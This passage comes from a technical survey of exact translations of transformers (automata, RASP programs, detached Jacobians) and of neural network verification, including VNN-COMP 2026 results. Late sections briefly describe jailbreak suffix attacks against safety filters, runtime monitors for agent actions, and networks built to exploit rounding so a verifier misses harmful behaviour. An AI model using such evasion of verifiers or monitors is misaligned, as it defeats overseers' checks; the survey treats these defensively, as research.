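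A formula that avoids individual gates can still be unreadable. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* that translations into logic usually create a separate formula for each coordinate of the model's internal vectors. These coordinates generally have no meaning of their own, so the formulas don't either.

### Weighted automata

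*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a different target for translation, weighted automata, with the aim of verifying language models. A weighted automaton has a finite number of states and a number on every transition. To compute its output for a string, we multiply the numbers along each path that reads the string, then add up the results. Algorithms already exist for comparing weighted automata and checking their properties.

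Agarwal and colleagues start with a transformer that has a single attention layer. They rewrite attention as a recurrence that reads one token at a time and updates the sum of the exponentiated scores and the weighted average of the values. This step is exact, although the printed output formula mistakenly divides by the sum a second time. But the scores depend on the query of the last token, which isn't known until the text ends. With one layer and no position encodings, we could keep a separate sum and average for every possible last token, but this fails with more layers because the query then depends on the whole text.

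The next step is usually approximate. Agarwal and colleagues build a Hankel matrix, a table with a row for every possible beginning of a string and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the model's output for the beginning and ending joined together. A weighted automaton with r states can reproduce the model's outputs exactly if and only if the full, infinite table has rank r, meaning that all its rows are combinations of r of them. In practice they cut the table off at some length. If the shortened table has rank r, their theorem gives an r-state automaton that is exact up to that length. Otherwise the automaton is an approximation with a bound on its error.

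Even very simple attention fails the condition for an exact automaton on all strings. Suppose a layer attends equally to all positions and averages 1 for each a and 0 for each b, so its output is the share of a's. When the beginning is an a followed by i b's and the ending is j b's, the output is 1/(i + j + 1). These outputs form the Hilbert matrix, whose rank keeps growing with its size, so no weighted automaton computes the share of a's for strings of every length.

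The table also grows exponentially with the length of the strings. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁵ beginnings of up to three tokens, and the table has about 10³⁰ entries. Agarwal and colleagues say this is why they haven't tried the method on real transformers. They also propose a test that compares samples of a model's text with a known automaton. A model that passes is probably close to the automaton, but the test can't prove that the model never produces a particular text.

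### Extracting programs from trained transformers

Programs can be easier to read than formulas, because a single instruction can apply to every position. RASP is a small programming language whose instructions mirror the parts of a transformer. "Select" scores pairs of positions as attention does, "aggregate" averages values using the resulting weights, and elementwise operations correspond to the feed-forward blocks.

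Huang and colleagues prove that a transformer in the style of GPT-2 has an exactly equivalent program in their dialect of RASP, provided that a fixed linear map can replace each normalisation step without changing the output. The program covers every path that information can take through the layers, so its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol in a string, a one-layer model became a program of 56 lines and a four-layer model became one of 16,201,616 lines.

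They then removed every part that had little effect on the output. Both programs shrank to the same three lines, which compute each symbol's share of the string and output the symbol with the largest share. A program for copying a string without repeated symbols was almost as short. It first stores, at each position, the symbol before it, then finds the position whose stored symbol matches the current one and outputs the symbol at that position.

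The short programs are not exact translations. Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the program makes the same predictions as the model on at least 90% of test strings. Models trained on strings of up to 50 symbols also worked on strings of up to 150 for eight algorithmic tasks and 14 simple formal languages. Huang and colleagues succeeded on all eight tasks and nine of the languages. They extracted no program from models that failed on longer strings.

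One of the programs handles brackets nested at most four deep. It compares the shares of opening and closing brackets so far, and allows a closing bracket only if there have been more opening ones. Li and Cotterell proved that no fixed-precision transformer of the kind they study can handle these brackets in strings of every length. The results don't conflict, because rounding errors in the shares don't matter at 150 symbols.

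Other researchers change the architecture to make extraction easier. *Weights to Code* (2026) introduces a "Discrete Transformer" and a program that extracts Python code from it. The program identifies attention patterns with statistical tests and fits short formulas to the arithmetic, so the code can differ from the model. In 2023, Friedman and colleagues proposed Transformer Programs, which are transformers restricted so that their choices become discrete by the end of training and translate directly into code. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) reports that accuracy can fall as the choices become discrete, but that readable code made errors easier to trace. One program correctly counted seven occurrences of a symbol but couldn't give the answer, because seven wasn't among its output labels.

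All these experiments use small models and narrow tasks. The largest settings Huang and colleagues list are four layers and vectors of 256 numbers, or roughly three million weights outside the embeddings. A model with 70 billion weights is more than 20,000 times larger. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to be equivalent to a simple program, because its training data are so varied, but it might contain short programs for particular tasks. Researchers have already found attention heads in language models that work much like the copying program.

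## What does it show that a language model can be written as a matrix at one input?

Exact formulas for a whole transformer are too long to read, and the short programs extracted from small transformers are only approximate. Golden keeps an exact translation to a manageable size by covering only one text. Each token has its own matrix. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding (the vector that represents the token at the model's input) and adding the results gives the model's output for that text. In a revised version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), Golden presents these matrices as a way to interpret the model.

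### Why ordinary derivatives don't reproduce the output

The idea comes from ReLU networks without biases. The Jacobian of a function is the matrix of its partial derivatives, which measure how fast each output changes with each input. Inside a linear region of such a network, the Jacobian contains the coefficients of the region's formula, so multiplying it by the input gives the output. The example network's formula at (1, 2) is −x, so its Jacobian there is (−1, 0). Golden credits Mohan and colleagues, who used this property in 2019 to study networks that remove noise from images.

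The same multiplication fails for a transformer. One reason is Swish, the smooth function in the feed-forward blocks, which equals z · s(z), where s(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). At z = 2, s is 0.881 and Swish is 1.762. But the derivative there is 1.091, and multiplying it by the input gives 2.182 instead of 1.762. The product is too large because the derivative includes the change in s as well as the change in z. If we freeze s at 0.881, the function becomes 0.881z, its derivative is 0.881, and 0.881 × 2 gives the correct 1.762.

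### Freezing a whole transformer

Golden does the same for every nonlinear step. Let x* stand for the embeddings of the actual text, and x for embeddings that can vary:

- **Normalisation** computes x / r(x), where r(x) measures the size of the vector. The frozen version is x / r(x*).
- **The gate in a Llama feed-forward block** computes Swish(Wx) ⊗ Zx, where W and Z are weight matrices and ⊗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The frozen version is Swish(Wx*) ⊗ Zx.
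- **Attention** at position i computes the sum of aᵢⱼ(x) V xⱼ over all visible positions j, where aᵢⱼ is the attention weight and V is the matrix that produces the values. The frozen version uses aᵢⱼ(x*) instead.

The same rules apply in later layers to the vectors each layer receives. The rest of the model is already linear, including the step that adds each block's output to its input.

Each frozen step gives the original result when it receives the original input. The first step therefore passes the correct vectors to the second, the second to the third, and so on. A chain of linear steps is itself linear, so the final output is

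y = J₁x₁* + J₂x₂* + … + Jₖxₖ*,

where Jᵢ is the matrix for token i. Together these matrices form the detached Jacobian, after the programming command that makes software treat a quantity as a constant when it differentiates. The model can't have biases, because a matrix times the input can't represent an added constant. Many open models have none.

In Llama 3.2 3B, each embedding has 3,072 numbers, so each matrix has about 9.4 million entries. According to Golden, computing the matrices for eight tokens takes about 10 seconds on one graphics processor, and a similar computation for Qwen 3 14B takes 20 seconds. For longer texts, Golden computes only the most important directions of each matrix. For the longest text tested, which had just over 400 tokens, Golden computed one direction per matrix.

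### What Golden found

The first version covers six model families, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, with models up to Llama 3.3 70B. The test sentence was "The bridge out of Marin is the". Golden measured an error of about 10⁻³ of the output's size at 16-bit precision and 10⁻⁶ at 32-bit. The revised version reports less than 10⁻¹³ at 64-bit, for models up to Qwen 3 14B. The error shrinks as the precision rises, as we would expect if it comes only from rounding. The ordinary Jacobian did not come close to reproducing the output.

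Golden studies the matrices using the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into pairs of directions, one for inputs and one for outputs. Each pair has a singular value, the factor by which the matrix stretches the part of the input that lies along the pair's input direction. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of these squares. It is 1 if only one singular value is nonzero. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B.

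Golden then looked for the tokens whose vectors best match each direction. For the sentence about the bridge, Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most". The leading output directions matched "most" and "first", and the leading input directions matched "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with some tokens with no clear connection to the text. In Qwen 3 14B, which predicted "only", the directions in early layers were unintelligible. By layer 25 they matched words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit", and layer 33 added "deck", "coast" and "Nile".

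Golden also compared the two smaller models on the 100 phrases. After "The broken", one of Qwen's directions matched the Chinese words for "vase", "necklace" and "window". By Golden's count, only 38 of the 100 phrases fit this pattern, although Golden also writes that such foreign words appear in nearly every example. Golden infers that Qwen uses one set of concepts across languages.

Golden's main argument for the method is that it needs no training. The common alternative, a sparse autoencoder, is a second network that splits a model's activations into simpler features, and researchers must train a new one for each model and layer. The detached Jacobian works immediately on any suitable model and covers the whole computation from input to output. Golden suggests checking the leading directions for signs of bias, misinformation or toxic content. In an online comment, Golden makes the stronger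 claim that the matrices capture exactly how a model computes a representation for a particular input.

### Many matrices give the same output

For any nonzero input x and any output y, the matrix

y xᵀ / (xᵀx)

also sends x to y, because xᵀx is just the squared length of x. At (1, 2) this gives (−0.2, −0.4), one of the infinitely many linear maps that match the example network there. For a text with several tokens, we can give token i the matrix y xᵢᵀ divided by the sum of all the tokens' squared lengths. These matrices reproduce the output exactly, but we can write them down without knowing any of the model's weights.

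They also share the most striking properties that Golden reports. Each has a stable rank of exactly 1, an input direction that matches the token in the text, and an output direction that matches the model's prediction. So a low rank and directions that match the prompt and the prediction are weak evidence about how the model works. Words in the second and third directions, such as "deck" and "coast", are better evidence, because the simple matrices have no second or third direction.

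Golden's matrices come from the model's weights, but they also depend on which terms we freeze. Suppose a gate outputs Swish(a) · b, where a = 2 and b = 3. Swish(a) is about 1.762, so the output is about 5.285. Golden's rule for Llama freezes Swish(a), which leaves 1.762b and attributes the whole output to b. We could instead freeze b and the sigmoid s(a), which leaves 2.642a and attributes the whole output to a. Both versions are linear, use the same weights and give the same output, so exactness gives no reason to prefer either.

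The low rank doesn't by itself support Golden's conclusion that a few directions are enough to approximate the whole computation. We also have to know how much of the actual embedding lies along the leading directions. For example, a matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 1 has a stable rank of 1.01, but its leading direction contributes nothing to the output for the input (0, 1).

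### What the frozen attention weights leave out

Suppose the current word gives two earlier words the attention weights 0.88 and 0.12. The frozen attention step adds up the two words' values using these weights. The current word determined the weights through its query, but none of the result is attributed to it. A different current word might reverse the weights, but the frozen step would still use 0.88 and 0.12.

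Writing a model as a matrix at one input can leave out the interesting part of its algorithm, as it does for the copying program from the previous section. If that program finds its match at position 7, the frozen version only copies the symbol there. The matrices don't contain the rule for finding that position.

The formula for a linear region of a ReLU network comes with inequalities that define the set of inputs where it holds. The detached Jacobian has no such region, and Golden acknowledges that it can be extremely different at a nearby input. The revised version of the paper therefore changes its description of the model from locally linear to "pointwise" linear.

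Golden replies that this matters less for language models, since real inputs are always tokens and never points between them. This is true, but we often want to know what a model would do if one word of the prompt were different. Replacing a word can change the attention weights and gates throughout the model, and with them the matrices of the unchanged words, so we would have to run the model on the new prompt and recompute everything.

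### Steering as a test

An explanation should help predict what happens when we intervene in the model. In one such intervention, Golden computed the matrices at a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", which the models continue with "Bridge". Golden then multiplied them by the embeddings of an unrelated text and mixed the result into the layer's normal output for that text. Qwen 3 8B continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Gemma 3 12B, given a sentence about a trip to New York, mentioned a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge".

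Golden presents these as pilot results. Their success can't come from the exactness of the matrices, which is Golden's explanation, because the matrices are exact only for "The Golden Gate" and here they multiply a different text. A simpler explanation is that a matrix with a stable rank close to 1 turns most inputs into multiples of nearly the same vector, so using it may have much the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the layer, a common way to steer language models. Comparing the two directly would show whether the matrix contributes anything more.

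### What ordinary Jacobians can predict

The ordinary Jacobian also gives an exact match at one input if we allow a constant. The function f(x*) + J(x − x*) equals the model's output at x*, and it is the best linear prediction for small changes around it. For Swish at z = 2, this is the tangent line:

| z | Swish | Frozen version | Tangent line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.762 | 1.762 |
| 2.1 | 1.871 | 1.850 | 1.871 |
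| 3 | 2.858 | 2.642 | 2.852 |

Both are exact at 2, but only the tangent line has the correct slope there. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that a prediction from the tangent line is useful over a smaller range where the function curves strongly.

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, tested whether one linear prediction works for many texts. They computed the ordinary Jacobian of each layer of Gemma-2-2B at 50 different activations and scored the similarity of the leading directions from 0 to 1. The similarity was about 0.8 in early and late layers but lower in the middle, where it reached about 0.5 for prompts on the same subject. They describe Golden's result as linearity along a single run of the model, whereas theirs compares different runs.

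They used this similarity to steer models. They computed each layer's Jacobian once, at an average activation, and used it to predict how a change in one layer would affect later ones. At every layer, a controller measures how far the activation is from a target and corrects it. The table compares this controller with a simpler one that has the same targets but doesn't use Jacobians. The truthfulness score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

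| Model | Toxic outputs: unsteered | Simple | With Jacobians | Truthfulness: unsteered | Simple | With Jacobians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% | 0.80% | 0.18% | 48.6 | 58.3 | 67.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% | 0.66% | 0.12% | 46.2 | 63.0 | 63.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% | 0.60% | 0.12% | 53.2 | 61.5 | 76.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72% | 0.28% | 0.22% | 55.3 | 78.5 | 84.7 |

The controller with Jacobians did better in all eight comparisons, although in two the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. But when Skifstad and colleagues steered Qwen-2.5-14B towards truthfulness, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 78.8% to 71.7%.

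This is much stronger evidence of practical use than three examples, but it doesn't show that the linear predictions are accurate, because a controller that measures its errors can correct for a poor prediction. Skifstad and colleagues also derived a limit on how far the activations can be from their targets, and it held at every layer in ten test runs. But the limit depends on how strongly each layer curves, which they estimated from samples, so it isn't guaranteed to hold for other texts.

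### Averaging over many texts

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) also uses ordinary Jacobians, but its method, the Jacobian lens, is not exact at any single input. The lens averages the Jacobians from a given layer to the last one over a thousand prompts and over all later positions in each. Multiplying an activation by this average gives a list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. The paper explains that it averages because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to mention a concept with how the model uses that concept in that prompt. The same reason applies to Golden's matrices.

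*How to track your tangent space* (2026) compares averaged Jacobians with exact local ones in Qwen, OLMo and LLaMA models, and suggests that context-specific information adds noise to the local ones. Yan and colleagues prove that if the activations are normally distributed, the average Jacobian is the slope of the linear map that best predicts the later outputs across all texts. Real activations aren't exactly normal, and in Qwen3-8B the error was largest in the early layers. The Anthropic paper is more favourable to Golden's approach, because it reports that its main findings also hold with frozen attention weights. But these findings concern which concepts a model represents, and freezing could still hide how it computes them.

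*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, makes the same distinction. The reviewer replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, but expects the lens to reveal which variables a model stores but very little about the algorithm that produces them. Golden's comment about capturing exactly how a model computes a representation was a reply to this point. For the copying program, the detached Jacobian would show which symbol the model copied, but not how the model found it.

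## How large a network can exact methods verify, and does the proof hold for the deployed model?

A proof about a set of inputs needs a translation that is exact on the whole set, as the mixed-integer program is on a box. A matrix that reproduces a language model's output for one text can't be used to prove anything about other texts. In 2017 Tjeng and colleagues applied mixed-integer programming to a network of about 100,000 ReLUs, but the network misclassified most of its test images. Since 2020, developers have compared their verifiers every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Its results are a good measure of what exact verification can do now.

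### The 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's rules and results. Each problem consists of a network, a time limit and a property, which defines what counts as a violation. A tool gets 10 points for either proving that no violation exists or finding one, and no points if it runs out of time. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers ran 13 tools on rented computers of equal cost. The regular track had 3,373 problems, grouped into 24 sets of related problems called benchmarks.

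The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties (59%) and refuted 1,182 (35%). It gave one wrong answer and left 208 problems (6%) unresolved, a category that covers timeouts, crashes and "unknown". The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems without a wrong answer. Two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

These are the winner's results on some of the benchmarks:

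| Benchmark | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
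| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Almost a third of the problems came from the tiny sentence classifiers. Without them, the winner's share of solved problems falls from 94% to 91%. For both sets of photographs, the proposers had removed the images that a basic method could verify, so the remaining images were harder than average.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner proved every property of VGG16 but left 39% of the problems unresolved for transformers almost two thousand times smaller. Some of the VGG16 properties allow only one pixel to change, and such a small set of inputs leaves most neurons stable.

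Katz and colleagues studied the same aircraft networks in 2017, when some properties took days to check. Three tools have now solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and the winner needed about two seconds for many of them. Another benchmark had 100 random 3-SAT formulas rewritten as ReLU networks, much as in the proof that verification is NP-hard. Four tools solved all 100, so worst-case hardness didn't prevent success on these formulas, which had up to 100 variables.

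### Has the limit moved?

α,β-CROWN also won the year before. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, it solved 2,575 problems in a regular track of 16 benchmarks. That was 95% of the total, slightly more than in 2026, but the 2026 track included several harder benchmarks that had been in a separate track before.

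The changes were mixed on the benchmarks used in both years. The winner solved 160 of the 200 problems with 100 classes of photographs, up from 129. The winning count rose from 175 to 177 for 200 classes and fell from 125 to 123 for the vision transformers. Some benchmarks draw new problems each year, so small differences mean little.

Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method meant to make their robustness provable, which provide a better test of practical limits. The verifier α,β-CROWN could run for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. When each pixel could change by up to 8/255, the better of two networks was provably correct and robust on 35.5% of small colour photographs, compared with about 22.5% for Tjeng and colleagues' network.

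With changes of up to 2/255, a standard network and a wider version gave these results:

| Network | Correct on unaltered images | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The wider network looks less robust, but its true share could be as high as 74.6%, and the standard network's as high as 72.6%. Because of the timeouts, the verifier can't determine which is more robust, even with more than a quarter of an hour per image.

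### How α,β-CROWN works

The program replaces each unstable ReLU with two straight lines, one above its graph and one below. The upper line is the top of the triangle relaxation. The lower line is αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Both bounds hold for every input in the box, so the program can work backwards from the output until only the inputs remain.

In the example network, with x and y between −1 and 1, the output is g1 − h2 + h3. An upper bound takes three steps:

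1. As in the linear relaxation, the upper line for g1 limits the output to at most 2/3 − h1/3 − 2h2/3 + 2h3/3.
2. Here h1 and h2 have negative coefficients, so we replace them with their lower lines, α₁x and α₂y. We replace h3 with its upper line, (1 − y)/2.
3. The output is therefore at most 1 − α₁x/3 − (1 + 2α₂)y/3.

This expression is largest at x = y = −1, where it equals (4 + α₁ + 2α₂)/3. If both slopes are 1, the bound is 7/3. If both are 0, it is 4/3, the same as the linear program's bound. α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes step by step to improve the bound. It can stop at any time, because every choice of slopes gives a valid bound. The calculation needs only matrix operations, which a graphics processor can run for many cases at once.

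If the bound isn't good enough, the program splits on a neuron, as in the earlier branch and bound. With both slopes at 0, the straight lines limit the output to 1 when g1 is off and to 0 when it is on. This proves that the maximum is 1 without solving any linear programs.

Each case also fixes the sign of g1's pre-activation z. If g1 is on, z ≥ 0, so an upper bound stays valid when βz is added to it, for any β ≥ 0. The program optimises these multipliers together with the slopes. In the example, β = 0 is good enough, but in deeper networks the extra term can lower the bound considerably.

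Cutting planes reduce the number of cases. If the verifier finds that h2 and h3 can't both be on, it can add the inequality a2 + a3 ≤ 1 for their binaries, which excludes that combination in every other branch. For smaller networks only, α,β-CROWN also gives the mixed-integer program to a general solver, with the bounds l and u computed by the method above.

The exact encoding therefore still determines what counts as a proof or a violation, but most of the computation consists of bounding relaxed versions of the problem. A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple searches for a violation with a gradient attack, then tries to prove the property with straight-line bounds alone, without splitting. It found 85% as many violations as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, and 14 of its answers were wrong. The 27% is lower than it would have been if easy images had not been removed. So violations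 were mostly easy to find, but most of the proofs needed splitting or other refinements.

### Verifying transformers

Splitting eventually makes the bounds for a ReLU network exact, because the network is affine once we know whether each neuron is active. Softmax stays curved however finely we split the range of an attention score, so a verifier still has to enclose it between straight lines, which leaves a gap. More splits narrow this gap but never close it, so they are enough to prove a property only if it holds with some margin.

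*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) cites a 2023 method by Liao and colleagues that verifies transformers exactly if their attention uses sparsemax instead of softmax. For two scores, s and 0, sparsemax gives the first a weight of (1 + s)/2, limited to between 0 and 1. This function is piecewise linear, so binary variables can represent it. The optimisation problem also needs quadratic constraints for the products in attention. Ordinary language models use softmax, so the method doesn't apply to them.

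Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi keep softmax and solve one part of the problem exactly. They find the smallest possible weighted average of some fixed values, given the verifier's range for each attention score. The weights are the exponentials of the scores divided by the sum of those exponentials. For example, three tokens might have the values −1, 0 and 2, and each score's exponential might be anywhere from 1 to 3.

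A simple method bounds each weight separately. The weight on −1 is at most 3/5, and the weight on 2 is at least 1/7, so the average is at least −3/5 + 2/7, or about −0.31. No scores give this value, because the exponential for the remaining value would have to be 1 to reach the first bound and 3 to reach the second.

For the exact answer, fix all the exponentials but one. As a function of the remaining one, y, the average has the form (cy + A)/(y + D), where c is that token's value and A and D are constants. The sign of its slope depends only on cD − A, so the average either rises throughout or falls throughout, and the minimum lies at an end of the range. This leaves 2ᴷ combinations for K tokens. But at the minimum, tokens whose values lie below the average must have high scores, and those above it must have low ones. After sorting the tokens by value, we therefore have only K + 1 combinations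 to check:

| Exponentials for the values −1, 0 and 2 | Average |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1/3 |
| 3, 1, 1 | −1/5 |
| 3, 3, 1 | −1/7 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 1/3 |

The exact minimum is −0.2. No method can get a better bound from the score ranges alone, but a verifier that accounted for how the scores vary together might. The values also depend on the input, so the worst scores and worst values may never occur for the same input.

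In tests on images of handwritten zeros and ones, each divided into 16 patches, the exact step raised the share of verified images from 20% to 78% for changes of up to 0.03 per pixel. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. For a complete block with attention and a feed-forward part, trained on pictures of clothing, it rose from 5.6% to 14% for changes of up to 0.02. These models have a single block and no layer normalisation.

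The transformers in the competition are also small, with two or three layers and three attention heads. They classify about 60% of small photographs correctly. Their designers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is a fixed affine map after training. The proofs only had to cover changes of up to 1/255 per pixel. Some image generators in another benchmark contain larger transformers, but they have only five inputs.

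The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the transformer problems, whereas α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's proposers warn that it may not expose incorrect proofs, because they removed most images with a known violation. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so α,β-CROWN's 123 is the safer figure.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports bounds for a much larger model, GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The method uses derivatives to predict how the output changes, then widens the result by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, sampling and attacks revealed some false guarantees. With a factor of 2, 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model found none, but the share of inputs with a guarantee fell from 54% to 40% in one setting. Because the evidence for the safety factor comes from tests, these bounds are well-tested estimates rather than proofs.

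### What is available for large language models

A model with 70 billion parameters is almost a million times larger than the competition's vision transformers. Even if the bounds could handle that size, their errors would accumulate from layer to layer. Questions about texts of every length can also be EXPSPACE-complete in the worst case. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi point out that, for models this large, researchers offer guarantees about something other than the model's full computation.

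**Certified wrappers.** Erase-and-Check, by Kumar and colleagues, adds a safety filter in front of a language model. Suppose an attacker appends up to 20 tokens to a harmful request to deceive the filter. The wrapper deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20, and runs the filter on each shortened prompt. One of these prompts is the original request, so the attack fails if the filter recognises that request as harmful. This proof doesn't depend on how the filter works inside, but it applies only to attacks of the assumed form on requests that the filter recognises without the extra tokens.

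**Statistical bounds.** If a model gives no forbidden answer to 3,000 prompts drawn at random, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such prompts is below about 0.1%. At that rate, a service that answers a million prompts a day could fail a thousand times a day. The bound doesn't apply to attacks, because attackers don't choose prompts at random. Related methods adjust a model's answers so that they meet a target error rate on average.

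A runtime monitor can check each action an AI agent is about to take and block any that break a rule, such as a ban on deleting files outside a certain folder. If the monitor checks every action and works correctly, the rule holds whatever the model computes. The developers have to state the rule in terms of actions a program can recognise, and they learn nothing about whether the model will produce actions that break it.

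A robustness proof applies to the network itself and covers every input in a set. None of these alternatives gives that guarantee, but a wrapper or a monitor may be more useful in practice because it can protect a system whose model nobody can verify.

### Real numbers and computer numbers

The proofs described so far concern functions of real numbers. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after nearly every operation, so the deployed network computes a slightly different function.

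The difference can be large if someone designs the network to exploit it. Suppose we add the term

1 − ((100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000)

to the output of the example network. In real arithmetic the term is 0 and changes nothing. For x and y between 0 and 1, the output is then minus the smaller of the two, so a verifier can prove that it never exceeds 0. But near 100 million, 32-bit numbers are 8 apart. The computer rounds 100,000,001 back to 100,000,000, the term becomes 1, and the network outputs 1 at (0, 0). If the computer happens to subtract the two large numbers first, the term is 0 again.

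Researchers have used rounding errors to attack verified networks. In 2020, Jia and Rinard found images that a network misclassified even though a complete verifier had declared the network robust on them. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues showed how to build a network whose harmful behaviour a verifier misses because of its own rounding errors. In 2025, Szász and colleagues found that a deployed network's output can fall outside the verifier's bounds even if the verifier allows for its own rounding and bounds the real-valued output correctly, because the deployed output depends on the precision and order of operations on the device. They built networks that detect these conditions and change their behaviour accordingly.

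If nobody has tampered with the network, a proof that the correct class wins by a clear margin will probably still hold despite rounding, because a single 32-bit operation whose result is near 1 is off by at most about 0.00000006. To be certain, we need a bound on the total error for the actual hardware and software. A network with compressed weights is a different function, so it needs its own proof.

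Rounding has also caused problems in the competition. In 2025 the organisers discovered that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they published two sets of results, one with no tolerance for such errors and one with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. In a benchmark with 50 hidden violations, α,β-CROWN received credit for finding all 50, yet with no tolerance two other tools also received credit for 30 proofs that there was no violation. With the 10⁻⁶ tolerance, the number of wrong results for these two tools rose by 30.

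A tolerance creates a problem of its own, because it changes the question. If the output must stay below 1 and its true maximum is 0.9999999, the property holds, but a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ turns the maximum into a violation. In 2026 the organisers therefore checked each counterexample as follows:

1. The input must satisfy the stated limits exactly.
2. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software and ignore the output that the tool reported.
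3. If this output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof loses points.
4. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but the others lose none.

Two contradictory answers can therefore both earn full points in a borderline case. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference run also rounds, so the rule makes the decision reproducible, but the decision still depends on the software.

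Nothing similar exists yet for proofs, so the organisers notice a false one only if another tool finds a violation or they know the answer in advance. They hope eventually to require each verifier to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. This would guard against bugs in verifiers, which are large programs, but the deployed network could still differ from the one in the proof.

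### Which properties can we write down?

A verifier also needs a precise property to check. Such properties are fairly natural to write for collision avoidance, because the inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed, and the outputs are instructions to turn. Robustness around one image is also easy to write down, although the box of allowed pixel changes is only a substitute for the set of images that look similar.

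One benchmark gets closer to the intended meaning by adding a second network, a generator that takes an image of a handwritten digit and a few numbers and produces a slanted version of the digit. The verifier treats the generator and the classifier as a single network and checks every slanted version within a certain range. The winning verifier solved all 72 problems. Each proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, so its value depends on how well those images represent slanted digits.

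Language is harder, as the sentence classifiers show. Their designers wanted guarantees that a chatbot recognises when a user asks whether it is human, and that a medical assistant recognises risky questions. They made variants of each relevant sentence with typing errors, changed words or new phrasing. They used an existing language model to turn the variants into vectors, and drew the smallest box around them in 30 dimensions. They then had to verify that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label.

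The winner proved 418 of these properties and refuted 662, but these results don't translate directly into claims about sentences. A refutation may rest on a point in the box that no sentence produces, and a proof doesn't cover a rephrasing whose vector lies outside the box. The proofs also don't cover the language model that produces the vectors or the reply the chatbot then gives.

In 2026, competition organisers introduced a richer language for stating properties. A property can now involve several networks, or one network applied to several inputs, as in "a larger input never gives a smaller output". Many of the properties people want from a language model still can't be stated this way, because they have no numerical definition.

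Nobody can yet write "the model is honest" as a formula that exact methods could check. We would need to define which conversations to cover and which replies count as dishonest. Whether a false reply is a lie or a mistake depends on what the model believes, so we would also need a formula for the model's beliefs in terms of its activations. A developer could instead train a second network to label replies as honest or dishonest, and verify the two networks together. A successful proof would show that the second network never labels a reply dishonest, but the model could still deceive people wherever that label is wrong.

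## When does a translation help people understand a network?

A verifier can prove that a network is robust without anyone learning how the network works. Testing whether someone understands a network is harder, partly because it isn't clear what counts as understanding. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks into algorithms that people can follow, and treats the definition of understanding as an open question.

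Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a quantitative test of understanding in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Anyone can prove how accurate a model is by running it on every possible input. Someone who understands how the model works should be able to prove a similar accuracy with much less computation. Better understanding should give a shorter proof, a stronger guarantee or both.

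### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from different random starting weights, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one attention layer with one head and no feed-forward block. It stores each number as a vector of length 32 and has about 8,300 weights. On average, the transformers are right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

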